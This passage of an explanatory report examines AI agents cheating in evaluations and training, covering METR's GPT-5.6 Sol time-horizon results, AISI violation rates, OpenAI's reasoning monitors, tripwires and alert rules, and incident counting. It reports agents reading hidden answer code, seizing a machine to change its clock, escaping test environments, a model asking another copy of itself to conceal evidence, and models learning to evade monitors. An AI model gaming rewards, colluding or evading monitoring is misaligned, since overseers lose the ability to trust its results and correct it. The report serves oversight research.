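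AISI reviewed every run and gives the total number, which makes its account more useful than a list of incidents. It found violations in 8 percent of the runs, but its review may have missed some. If it caught half of the affected runs, the true share would be about 16 percent. AISI is also reporting on its own test, although it plans an outside review by METR and is checking past evaluations for similar unnoticed behaviour.

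### A measurement that depends on catching cheats

Cheating can make a measurement unreliable even when it harms nobody. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

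| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure would put GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The 270-hour figure would put it far ahead of both. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. It judged from other test results and the general trend that the model wasn't much more capable than its rivals.

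Counting every cheating attempt as a failure can make the model look weaker than it is, because an agent that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving those attempts out can make the model look stronger than it is if agents cheat mainly on tasks that are too hard for them, and it also left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks.

The usual method also works only if METR detects the cheating. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take a person a day. It solves six honestly, cheats successfully on eight and fails six. Counting the cheats as failures gives a success rate of 30 percent, so the model's time horizon is less than a day. But if METR notices only four of the eight cheats, the other four count as successes. The success rate rises to 10 out of 20, or 50 percent, and the horizon appears to be a full day.

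METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misconduct was so easy to see, because if OpenAI could detect cheating and attempts to conceal it, it would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies. But METR says a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade the monitoring. Models have learned to do this in experiments that penalised them when a monitor flagged their behaviour. OpenAI's incident records already included a case in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release test can't settle the question, because evaluators would need extensive access to the developer's internal systems.

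OpenAI reviewed this evaluation before METR published it. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Monitoring that OpenAI and AISI describe

Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has extended its monitoring of reasoning text to evaluations and reinforcement learning for its most advanced models. It aims to cover every use in which a model has access to tools. The monitors read the available reasoning, individual tool actions and sequences of activity, and look for signs of cheating, deception, sabotage, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards. Sequences matter because a single message on a package server can look harmless even when it is one of thousands that together form a message board.

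Under the plan, OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most serious alerts reach somebody at any time of day. If the responders can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued even though the responders knew the alert was real. The company is working on software that would stop an evaluation if nobody responds.

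A rule like this makes false alarms disruptive. If OpenAI ran 20,000 agents in one evaluation and the monitor wrongly raised a serious alert about 0.1 percent of them, the responders would receive 20 false alerts. If each took the full 30 minutes to rule out, they would spend ten hours on a single evaluation, and any alert they couldn't rule out in time would stop the work. Staff under this pressure might dismiss alerts too readily, like the testers who approved almost every command after a long session.

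OpenAI also plans to set tripwires, decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them. These resemble the planted loopholes in detection experiments, but they are used during real work. Tripwires should cause few false alarms because they don't require judging whether a strange action is legitimate, but they can only catch agents that happen to touch them.

OpenAI also plans to use "alignment reward models" throughout reinforcement learning to discourage misconduct, but this could undermine the monitoring. It doesn't specify whether these models will evaluate the agents' reasoning text. If they do, training could teach agents to leave out evidence of misconduct that the monitors need. METR had praised OpenAI in June for not training its models against their reasoning.

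AISI is introducing monitoring that runs during an evaluation and can block actions outside the test. It is also restricting internet access and checking that agents can solve each task in the intended way. The task checks may prevent much misconduct without any monitoring, since impossible or faulty tasks played a part in both AISI's test and the attack on Hugging Face. Zhong and colleagues similarly found that cheating fell sharply when they gave agents a way to report a faulty task.

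The two organisations are describing what they do and what they intend to do. Neither has published a detection rate for its new monitors on loopholes that the monitors' builders hadn't seen.

### Cases that leave no record

An incident report proves that at least one agent exploited a loophole. It can also show which signal revealed the exploit and what the staff did next, which is hard to learn from an experiment. It can't show how many similar cases went unnoticed, because nobody reported them.

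The agents in the published cases also did things that were easy to notice. They crashed a server, broke into another company, sent data through a suspicious network or posted thousands of messages in public. This may not be typical of loophole use, since an agent can also quietly copy an answer within its own sandbox.

OpenAI's review after the attack found several less conspicuous cases. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library while testing inputs against a hidden copy. It found a way to read the hidden copy, submitted the same code and received the reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a test website that offered no way to set the time. It took control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward. OpenAI went back over the records with better methods and found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems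 had increased over the training runs that produced the research model. By then, training had already rewarded the behaviour.

The number of reported incidents is a poor measure of how agents behave, because it also depends on how many incidents the developer notices and discloses. Suppose agents exploit unanticipated loopholes 100 times in one year, and the developer notices 10 percent of these cases. The next year they do so 50 times, but better monitors catch 40 percent. If the developer reports every case it notices, its count rises from 10 to 20 even though the true number has halved. A developer that monitors and discloses little can therefore look safer than one that does both thoroughly.

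The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving the agents of leading AI companies. Some agents escaped from their test environments, while others fabricated results or worked against what their users wanted. The incidents show that the problem isn't confined to one company or one test. But nobody knows how many runs they came from or how many of those runs were examined, so nobody can calculate an incident rate. Comparing the incidents found by two independent searches could give a rough, probably low, estimate of how many both missed.

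METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to let outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst. It also wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.
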